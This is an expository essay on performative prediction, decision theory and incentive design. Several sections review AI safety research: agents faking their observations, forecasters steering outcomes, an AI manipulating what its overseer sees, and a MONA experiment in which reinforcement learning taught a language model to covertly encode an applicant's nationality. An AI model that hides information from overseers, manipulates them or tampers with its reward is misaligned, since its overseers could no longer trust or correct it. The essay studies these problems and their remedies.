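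Some researchers in the field have added "decision-dependent uncertainty". A decision may change the probabilities of a fixed list of events, or it may change which events are possible or when the planner learns about them. Morton, Dowson and Pagnoncelli (2025), in *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs*, let decisions change the probabilities of moving from one market state to another. In one of their examples, demand for a product is either in a high or a low state each week, and the seller can advertise:

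| | Chance of a high state next week, without advertising | With advertising |
|---|---|---|
| High state now | 50% | 80% |
| Low state now | 50% | 70% |

Suppose a week in the high state brings in 10 more than a week in the low state, and a week of advertising costs 2.5. A seller who never advertises has high demand half the time, which is worth 5 a week on average. Constant advertising raises the share of high weeks to 7 in 9 and earns 5.28 after costs. Advertising only when demand is already high earns even more, 5.36, because advertising has a larger effect then. A planner who treated demand as exogenous would never advertise, since in that model advertising has a cost and no benefit.

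Morton and colleagues note that we can always expand the state of a model with decision-dependent probabilities so that the probabilities no longer depend on decisions. They prefer to keep the dependence because it makes the model clearer.

### The price of modelling the response

These calculations assumed that we know the response. To reach an effort of 2, the seller has to know that z averages 1 + 0.25θ, and real sellers rarely have such a formula. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes optimal decisions much harder to find than stable ones. The seller can check that 4/3 is stable with data from that effort alone, but checking that 2 is optimal requires knowing what customers would pay at every other effort.

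The agent can learn this only by varying its decisions. Morton and colleagues give the example of a seller who doesn't know how well advertising works. Advertising might raise the chance of a high state as in the table above, or by only 10 percentage points in either state. Without advertising, the chance is 50% under both hypotheses, so the seller could wait years without finding out which is true. Suppose the seller thinks both equally likely, advertises in a high week and gets another high week. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the more optimistic hypothesis rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. The seller may need to advertise for several more weeks to settle the matter, and will lose the money spent on it if advertising works badly.

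Retraining can supply some of the variation by accident. Hardt proves that if the response is linear and stays the same over time, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure it. The seller's first three efforts were 0, 1 and 1.25. The second change was a quarter of the first, which gives the 0.25 in the formula, and the seller could use it to go straight to 2. But a seller who started at 4/3 would never change effort, and so would never learn the response. If customers' tastes drift too, the ratio of the changes no longer measures the response.

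Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, acknowledge that the data's sensitivity to the deployed model is hard to measure directly because it depends on many factors. They propose to measure it through the difference in prediction errors between the data from two deployed models. This can help an agent judge whether retraining will converge, but it doesn't show what an untried decision would lead to.

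Even an agent that knows how the environment responds may have trouble finding the best decision. Many optimisation methods rely on convexity, which ensures that a decision is best overall if no small change would improve it. Perdomo and colleagues show that a loss that is convex for any fixed data can stop being convex once it includes the response. For example, suppose customers notice good service only when effort is at least 2, so that z is 1 for efforts below 2 and 3 otherwise. An effort of 1 earns a profit of 0.5, and slightly more or less effort reduces it, but an effort of 3 earns 4.5.

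The same thing happens in stochastic programming. For a fixed advertising plan, the expected cost is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of stock, and the standard algorithm approximates it from below with straight lines. If the seller can choose whether to advertise, the cost at each stock level is the lower of two such curves. There may be one good plan with little stock and no advertising, another with a lot of stock and heavy advertising, and nothing good in between. Morton and colleagues solve a convex approximation, so they are no longer guaranteed to find the best plan.

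A different problem arises when the decision is a forecast and the goal is accuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can reduce its errors either by learning to predict the world as it is or by steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Only a forecaster that takes its own influence into account has a reason to steer. In the hospital example, the average squared error is 0.24 for the forecast of 40% and 0.05 for the forecast of 95%, because a patient given the higher forecast goes untreated and almost certainly dies. The forecast of 95% is therefore performatively optimal, even though more patients die under it.

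Such a forecaster may also have a reason to exaggerate. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of heads rises with the forecast. If the chance is 0.6 + 0.2 × forecast, for example, a forecast of 75% matches the actual chance of heads. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the chance of heads is then only 77%, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, and this reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds. A reader's comment on the online essay *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the effect in the same way.

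One remedy is to make the forecaster ignore its influence. A "stop-gradient" is an instruction to a machine-learning program to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating how to improve. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that forecasters trained this way end up making forecasts that match what then happens. For the coin, that forecast is 75%. In the hospital, such a forecaster could still end up at 95%, since that forecast also comes true, but it would no longer gain by moving there from 40%.

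## Which effects of an action should count towards utility

A stop-gradient makes a forecaster ignore a real effect. Designers may want other agents to ignore some real effects too. For example, in the responsive bakery with insurance against quiet days, keeping customers away with small orders paid better than serving everyone. The owner's model is correct, but insurers don't intend to pay a bakery for driving away its customers.

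The insurer could rewrite the contract, which amounts to choosing a better reward. Another approach is to keep the reward and leave some of the action's effects out of the calculation. The agent then plans as if a variable were exogenous, although the designer knows that the agent's actions affect it.

### Utility from observations or from the world

The utility an agent can gain in unwanted ways depends first on where that utility comes from. Suppose a program orders the bakery's bread, and its reward is the day's profit as shown by the till. If the program can write to the till's records, it can enter a profit of 9 every day, whatever happens to the bread.

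In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this problem precise with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. Hibbard (2012) goes through their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent believes with probability P that the box exists. Using the box earns at least P per step on average, because a working box always gives the top reward of 1. Not using it earns at most rP + (1 − P), where r is the average reward available without the box if the box exists. The agent therefore prefers the box once P is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.9, this threshold is about 91%, and an agent that has such a box can become that sure by experimenting.

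Hibbard's remedy is for the agent to learn a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then compute its utility from a variable in that model. Hibbard compares the agent to an owner whose dogs are in another room. The owner cares about how the dogs actually are, and so wants to avoid being deceived about them.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains something like a switch, which keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875 per step. If it feeds itself false observations instead, these don't move the switch, so it has to guess and averages 0.5.

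The reasoning extends beyond this example. The agent's model includes the fact that it faked its observations, so faking them can't make the modelled world look better. It only costs the agent information that it needs for choosing well. Hibbard also proves that an agent would not rewrite its utility function in order to enjoy the delusion, because it would judge the change by the utility function it has now. (The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, and that the environment can't alter its program.)

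Hibbard acknowledges three limits. In a deterministic world that the agent has learned perfectly, further observations add no information, so the agent has no reason to keep them accurate. The designer must also describe the variable that matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in that model. Finally, Hibbard supports the main claim with two examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

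Model-based utility also doesn't solve the problem of the insured bakery. The bakery's customers actually stay away, so a correct model includes their absence. This kind of utility gives an agent a reason to model its environment accurately, but the agent may still change it in ways that nobody wanted.

### Counting only some causal paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses this second problem. It calls part of the state "delicate" if specifying a reward for that part is hard and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The designer of a news service may not want the service to manipulate its users' political beliefs, but would not want to write down the correct beliefs either.

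Their smallest example is a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in it. The robot could push the person into a river. Here the person's position is the delicate state:

```
           ┌──> robot's route ───────┐
action ────┤                         ├──> reward
           └──> person's position ───┘
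```

An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the action through that variable to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore delete the arrow from the action to the person's position. They delete it only in the calculation, since the robot can still push people. The score becomes:

score of action a = utility if the robot does a, but the person is where they would have been under a default action

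The designer can find that position by simulating a trusted default policy, by using a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or by assuming it stays as it is now. With the last option, an ordinary robot pushes the person and earns 10. A robot with the path-specific score takes the long way and earns 1, because its calculation still has the person on the path and so pushing would gain it nothing.

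If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way, because the calculation starts from where the person is now. Farquhar and colleagues checked this by making the robot act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, so its average reward rose to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each push, the average would have been 0.9, compared with −1 for a robot that pushes on purpose. For the same reason, the robot would get no credit for pulling the person out.

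A designer can also be more selective about which paths to cut. In the insured bakery, we might cut only the path that runs from orders through demand to the insurance payout. Whatever the bakery actually orders, the calculation then uses a payout of 4 a day, the average if it always served everyone. Small orders still lose customers but no longer increase the payout. Ordering 3 every day is again the best plan from a good start, and it is worth 90.

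Experiments alone generally can't measure a path-specific effect over more than one step, because nobody can observe a world in which the robot acted one way and the person responded as if it had acted another. To estimate the effect, the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

Sometimes the wanted and unwanted effects run through the same variable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an AI system whose human overseer can override it. The system might earn trust by behaving well, or it might manipulate what the overseer sees. Both routes pass through the overseer's observations, so the usual test for a control incentive flags both. To distinguish them, the paper suggests cutting the path from the system's conduct to those observations. If the system would still gain by influencing what the overseer sees, it is manipulating the overseer.

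### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

For a forecaster, the unwanted path runs through its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to cut it with chance. ("Oracle" is the usual name for an AI system that only answers questions.) Occasionally an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing:

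reward = score if there is an erasure, otherwise 0

The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer has no readers to influence. With a suitable scoring rule, its best answer is the average outcome it would expect if nobody read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. With a published forecast, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished forecasts, but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8 when that forecast was published. If the published forecast had been 10.5, the company would have earned 10.5.

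Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world. Anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false from the start. This is right for an investor who wants to know next year's profit. It matters less for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acted on them. A forecast of what happens if nobody is warned is just what they need. (That paper also moves the erasures into the oracle's planning model, so that nobody has to hide real answers.)

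Heitzig doesn't want to go back to asking for any answer that comes true. There may be several such answers, as in the hospital example, and an oracle that picks one is deciding what happens. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead use a fixed rule to choose a range that will contain the outcome however readers narrow it down. For the company above, the range would run from 6 to 10.5, if investors respond to a range about as they would to some number inside it. The fixed rule leaves the oracle no choice to abuse, but the answer is much vaguer.

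Armstrong and O'Rourke's design also restricts which questions people can ask. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

### Learners that shift their own data

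An incentive can also have no effect because the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive "hidden". Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news service can make its predictions more accurate by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner starts to do this.

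In one of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25, on average, to the current squared error and reduces the error at the next step.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

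| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's present reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. The experimenters set the discount factor to 0, so only the present reward should count and the agent should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is giving up present reward to improve its own future data.

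Simple learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, many learners failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still short-sighted, but when the procedure compared learners, those that had cooperated a step earlier had higher rewards, so it tended to copy them.

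Q-learning could fail even without such a population. In 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time, although only when the experimenters started it with a particular memory and state. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5. Q-learning treated this correlation between moves as an effect of the current move, so cooperating looked about as good as defecting.

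As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that one learner collects what another invested. This brought failures close to the level of the simple learners, except that small populations with replacement at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learners ended up mostly cooperating.

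They also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topic the service showed them, and those who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount. Context swapping didn't help here because the copies of the environment diverged, so a learner that moved between them was repeatedly given users with different tastes.

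### Incentives that come back

These results are a warning for all three proposals, because a designer can remove an incentive from the objective and bring it back through the training procedure. A company does something similar to population-based training when it tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the most clicks.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with language models. Its method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to control any later state or reward. In one test, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The test used data constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow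 did so only 70% of the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to covertly encode nationality in the text, for example by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this. But the encoding returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of passing the text to a frozen decision-maker, because the first step again earned more if it helped the second. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible beforehand, which means the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise.

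The length of a relationship can have the same effect as the training procedure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI adviser whose users approve of it more as they rely on it more. In the worked example, the first message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gains add up to 0.097 over 14 rounds and 0.102 over 15. The best adviser therefore never builds reliance if its memory resets after 15 rounds, but does if it resets after 16.

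Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset and never letting the consequences of its published predictions influence training or the choice of later versions. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them by accident. The first assumption is plausible for harms that would require coordinated errors across many questions. But the paper describes only the requirements for preparing the data, and the guarantee doesn't apply when people use the predictor as part of an agent.

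### Ignored effects still happen

An effect can persist even when an agent has no incentive to cause it. In Oberman's model, resetting the adviser's memory doesn't undo the influence it has already had on its user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found a similar limit when they tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the service to win users' loyalty. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Interests still drifted, though, as they did to some extent even when the service chose articles at random.

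They reply that the method is meant for states that are easy to damage on purpose but hard to damage by accident. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but not for someone who uses it as a hammer. People's political beliefs may be hard to damage by accident, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. The simulated users' interests were easy to damage this way, because the users came to like whatever they saw. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept that this kind of stability is hard to prove, and that the articles a person finds most interesting might also radicalise them.

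Another option is to penalise the agent for any change in the delicate state. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the agent's incentive to change it, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a convincing argument, and a penalised agent would have a reason to prevent that. This is a good argument against freezing people's opinions, but it is weaker where change in one direction is clearly harmful, as when customers stop coming to a bakery.

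If the responsive bakery's ordering program ignores its effect on demand and starts by ordering 1, it will keep ordering 1. The program gains nothing by driving customers away, but they still stay away.

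## The agent's own action: free choice or event in the world

An ordering program's next order follows from its code and inputs, so anyone who has both can work out the order in advance. The models so far treat the action as exogenous, like rain. The Bellman equation compares all the actions in a state as if the agent could take any of them, and the bakery's structural equations don't explain the policy that sets the order. But the action has causes inside the agent, and a customer, a competitor or another program may know enough about those causes to predict it. Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should infer from its own choice.

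### Savage, Jeffrey and a student's exam

In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a state of the world specifies everything relevant that the agent doesn't control. An act is a function from states to outcomes, and the agent picks the act whose outcomes are best on average, weighted by the probabilities of the states. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* describes a table in which the agent chooses the row and the state of the world determines the column. Savage's theory requires that the agent not believe it can influence the column, so his states are exogenous.

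It is easy to break this rule by accident. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam and writes down these utilities:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, so the student concludes that studying is a waste of effort. But studying raises the chance of passing from 20% to 90%. Savage could object that "pass" and "fail" are the wrong states. We could use facts about the student instead. There might be a 20% chance that the student would pass either way, a 70% chance of passing only with study, and a 10% chance of failing either way. Studying can't change which of these is true. It is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1 on average, while not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. (In the responsive bakery, we made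 the same repair by treating a random draw as exogenous instead of demand.)

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey saw no need for the repair. In the theory that Jeffrey published in 1965, an act is a proposition, such as "I study tonight", and has a probability like any other proposition. The expected utility of an act A is

Σ P(S | A) · U(A and S)

where the sum can run over any list of states S, whether or not the act affects them. The student can keep the original table and use the chances 0.9 and 0.1 in the first row, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second, which again gives 0.1 and −0.6. Jeffrey's agent doesn't need to know which variables are exogenous, or even what causes what.

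However, P(S | A) measures how strongly the act indicates the state, and an act can indicate a state without helping to cause it. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972 and published in 1980, Stalnaker wrote that only an ostrich would count such evidence as a reason for acting. He proposed replacing P(S | A) with the probability that S would happen if the agent did A.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this proposal in 1978 and distinguished two theories. Evidential decision theory uses Jeffrey's formula, which measures how good it would be to learn that one will do A. Causal decision theory measures what doing A would bring about. Brian Skyrms's version of the causal theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes, splits the world into factors K that the act can't influence and factors C that it may influence:

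Σ P(K) · Σ P(C | K, A) · U(C, K, A)

The probability of K doesn't depend on A, just as P(z′ | z) doesn't depend on the action in an Exo-MDP. In the notation of causal models, the agent evaluates do(A).

### An imitator that fools itself

The two formulas can differ even in a simple learning problem. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program learns from many rounds but never sees what the expert knew. It learns to predict well, giving each box a 50% chance before the expert chooses and correctly predicting afterwards that the expert will find the prize.

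Now the program has to choose in the expert's place. It imitates the expert by picking each box with probability 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this pick like any other observation, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | picked 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

because the expert always picks box 1 when the prize is there and never picks it otherwise. The program is now certain that it will win, and it would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2. Its real chance is one half.

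The mistake is to use the expert's probabilities, 1 and 0, for a pick that the program made without the expert's knowledge. Under do(picked 1), the pick has the same probability q wherever the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | do(picked 1)) = (½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × q) = ½

As Ortega and colleagues put it, one can't learn from one's own actions, only from their effects. So the program can still learn from what it finds in the box. If there is a frog in box 1, the prize must be in box 2.

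The bakery could make the same mistake. Suppose again that half of all days are festival days, when demand is always high, and that on other days the chance of high demand is 0.6. An owner who knew the festival calendar would order 3 on festival days and 1 on the others. A program that imitates this owner without access to the calendar orders 3 on a random half of days. If it treats its own order as evidence, it infers a festival whenever it orders 3 and predicts a profit of 9, but the average profit on those days is 5.

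Ortega and colleagues were concerned with language models, which learn to imitate human writers. Someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. A model might produce the same sentence by chance and then treat it as evidence about the menu. The problem shrinks if the model has the information the writer had, because the sentence then adds nothing new.

To calculate the effect of an intervention, the program needs the causal order. If someone put the prize in whichever box the program picked, the program could correctly assign probability 1 to finding the prize there. Reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by leaving the agent out of the probabilistic model. In P(s′ | s, a), the action only selects the distribution over the next state and has no probability of its own.

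### Newcomb's problem

The program's certainty is a mistake, but in a puzzle invented by the physicist William Newcomb, an agent's choice is good evidence about what is in a box. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced the puzzle to philosophers. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor that is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

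| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works out the expected values if the choice counts as evidence:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. If we hold its contents fixed and write m for the chance that the million is there, the values are:

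- one box: 1,000,000 × m
- both boxes: 1,000,000 × m + 1,000

Taking both boxes is then worth 1,000 more, whatever m is. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box and a causal decision theorist takes both. They disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, because one box is then better by the first calculation.

People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so nearly always leave with a million. Schwarz's textbook compares this to business-class passengers being richer than economy passengers, although flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, people who took one box are rich because the predictor offered them a box with a million in it, and they would have been richer if they had taken both.

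The textbook also describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whether the box is empty or holds the million, the friend will advise the agent to take both boxes. It seems odd to ignore advice that we know a better-informed friend would give.

Evidential theorists even have to pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays $100,000. After seeing the contents, even an evidential theorist would take both boxes, because the choice would no longer be evidence about what the box contains. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so an agent who refuses to pay can expect only about $11,000, while one who pays and then takes one box can expect $890,000.

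Causal decision theory has its own difficult cases. In one from Gibbard and Harper, a man knows that Death will look for him at midnight in either Damascus or Aleppo, and is good at predicting where he will be. If he decides to stay in Damascus, he has reason to think Death will be there and that Aleppo would be safer. If he decides on Aleppo, the same reasoning favors Damascus. He can escape this by choosing with a coin toss, provided Death can't predict how the coin will land, because his location is then independent of anything Death knows about him.

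#### Smoking and the genes

More realistic versions involve a common cause. Suppose smoking didn't cause cancer, but a gene caused both cancer and a desire to smoke. In the textbook's example, smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The chance of cancer is 80% for smokers and 20% for everyone else. Jeffrey's formula gives 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 for smoking and −0.2 × 10 = −2 for not smoking, so it favours not smoking. But not smoking wouldn't change whether a person has the gene, so smoking would leave them better off by 1 either way.

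The philosopher Ellery Eells defended the evidential theory against such cases. People who feel the desire to smoke already have the evidence about their genes, and their decision adds none, so smoking also has the higher expected value under Jeffrey's formula. This defence seems right for people who know their own desires well. It works less well in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does.

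#### Is a decision an intervention?

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. In their account, which Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, the two sides accept the same principles of choice but disagree about a fact. Causal theorists think that deciding is an intervention, which cuts the act off from its usual causes, and evidential theorists think it isn't.

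Schwarz objects that the agent in Newcomb's problem can hardly regard the decision as uncaused, since the agent is confident that the predictor foresaw it. This is a good objection to treating decisions as literal interventions, but the case for taking both boxes doesn't depend on treating them that way. In Skyrms's formula, the contents of the boxes belong to K because the agent can't influence them, even if the choice was predictable.

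### When a prediction depends on the policy

Some causal decision theorists concede that a rational person who expected to face Newcomb's problem would try to become disposed to take one box. They still hold that once the predictor has acted, taking both is rational, even for someone with that disposition.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make this distinction precise. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, or policy. Leaving out the other mechanisms, the graph for Newcomb's problem looks like this:

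```
decision rule ───> act ──────────┐
      │                          ├──> money
      └──────────> prediction ───┘
```

There is no arrow between the act and the prediction. They are correlated because both depend on the decision rule, and we can now ask three different questions:

- What does the act indicate? Learning the act tells us about the rule, and the rule tells us about the prediction. This gives the evidential values of 990,000 and 11,000.
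- What would happen under do(act)? The intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the act and leaves the prediction alone. Taking both boxes gains 1,000.
- What would happen under do(rule)? Both the act and the prediction change. A rule of taking one box is worth 990,000 and a rule of taking both is worth 11,000.

The bakery can face a more ordinary version of this problem. Suppose customers know the owner's habits and, before leaving home, guess how much bread there will be. The chance of high demand is 0.8 if they expect 3 loaves and 0.4 if they expect 1. If the owner usually orders 1, ordering 3 today loses 3 on average, because customers didn't expect it. But a policy of ordering 3 every day earns an average of 5 once customers know about it, compared with 3 for a policy of ordering 1. Today's demand is therefore exogenous with respect to today's order but endogenous with respect to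 the policy.

#### Choosing a rule instead of an act

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, tells agents to choose the best decision rule. It agrees with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem, but the two give different answers if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. Evidential and causal theorists who see the million take both boxes, since their choice can't affect what is already in front of them. A predictor with 99% accuracy usually foresees this, so they rarely see the million and average about $11,000. An agent whose rule is to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees the million averages $990,010.

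MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories on these problems and on a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program:

| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| Functional | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

When a functional decision theorist decides whether to cooperate with its copy, it imagines that the program they share computes something different, which would change both copies at once. Choosing a rule isn't enough to explain why it cooperates, because physically altering one copy's rule would leave the other the same. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn from data what effects a "logical" intervention on the program would have.

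By contrast, we can measure the effects of ordinary acts by assigning them at random to similar agents, as long as the predictor doesn't foresee the assignment. We can measure the effects of rules the same way, except that we let the predictor respond to the assigned rules.

Letting the prediction depend on the rule also avoids a contradiction. If the prediction depended on the act, an agent who saw the prediction could always do the opposite and make it wrong, as with the public forecasts that could never come true. A predictor can still be right about what the agent would do on seeing, say, a full box.

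### Finding the decisions in a causal model

In these examples we knew from the start which variable was the agent's decision. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanism variables to identify the decision by experiment. In its example, a mouse on the middle square of three can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time.

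If the experimenters reduce the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns this over many trials, it will start going left. The mouse's decision rule therefore depends on the mechanism that places the cheese, even though the mouse moves before it reaches the cheese. If the experimenters had instead moved the cheese for a single trial without warning, the mouse would still have gone right. Changing the probability is an intervention on a mechanism, while moving the cheese once is an intervention on an ordinary variable.

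Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone isn't one either, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. For the same reason, a trained policy usually isn't an agent by this definition, while the training process is.

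In the fixed bakery, for example, if the cost of a loaf rose from 7 to 9, ordering 3 would lose 1 a day on average, while ordering 1 would earn 1. An owner would switch to ordering 1, but a program fixed to order 3 would keep doing so unless someone retrained or rewrote it.

The same test applies to variables that a planner treats as noise. In the bakery example for Lucas's critique, the customers' visits count as decisions, because customers came back once they believed that the shop would no longer run out of bread.

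### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) question whether an agent can separate itself from its environment. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change. For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and the best action is the input with the best result. Emmy is made of the same materials as everything else and is too small to hold a complete model of the world, and her choice is itself a fact about that world.

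A choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill shows why this might matter. Suppose an agent knows itself so well that it is certain it will take the $10. To work out what taking the $5 would lead to, Jeffrey's formula needs

P(outcome | take 5) = P(outcome and take 5) / P(take 5) = 0/0

which is undefined.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse and take the $5. Suppose it looks for a proof about what each choice would give, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". The argument has three steps:

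1. If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5.
2. The sentence would then be true. The first half is obviously true, and the second half is true because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.
3. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, the agent can then prove the sentence itself.

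Given enough time, the agent finds this proof and takes the smaller bill. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent's conclusion is logically correct.

Defenders of a boundary have several replies. Isaac Levi held that agents have no probabilities for their own acts while deliberating, so the division by zero never arises. James Joyce allows such probabilities, but argues that agents who regard themselves as free needn't base them on earlier evidence about what they will do. Christopher Hitchcock recommends that agents pretend their acts have no causes. This is easy in a causal model, because do(take 10) replaces whatever normally determines the choice, and the model then predicts a payoff of $10.

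Demski and Garrabrant accept that the right answer is easy to see from outside. But whoever describes the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they consider most of the work of solving it. An agent inside the world can't observe how the world depends on its choice, so it has to get the causal model from somewhere else. This is a gap in the theory. In the case of the two bills, though, pretending that the action is a free choice seems harmless, because nothing else in the world depends on how the agent decides.

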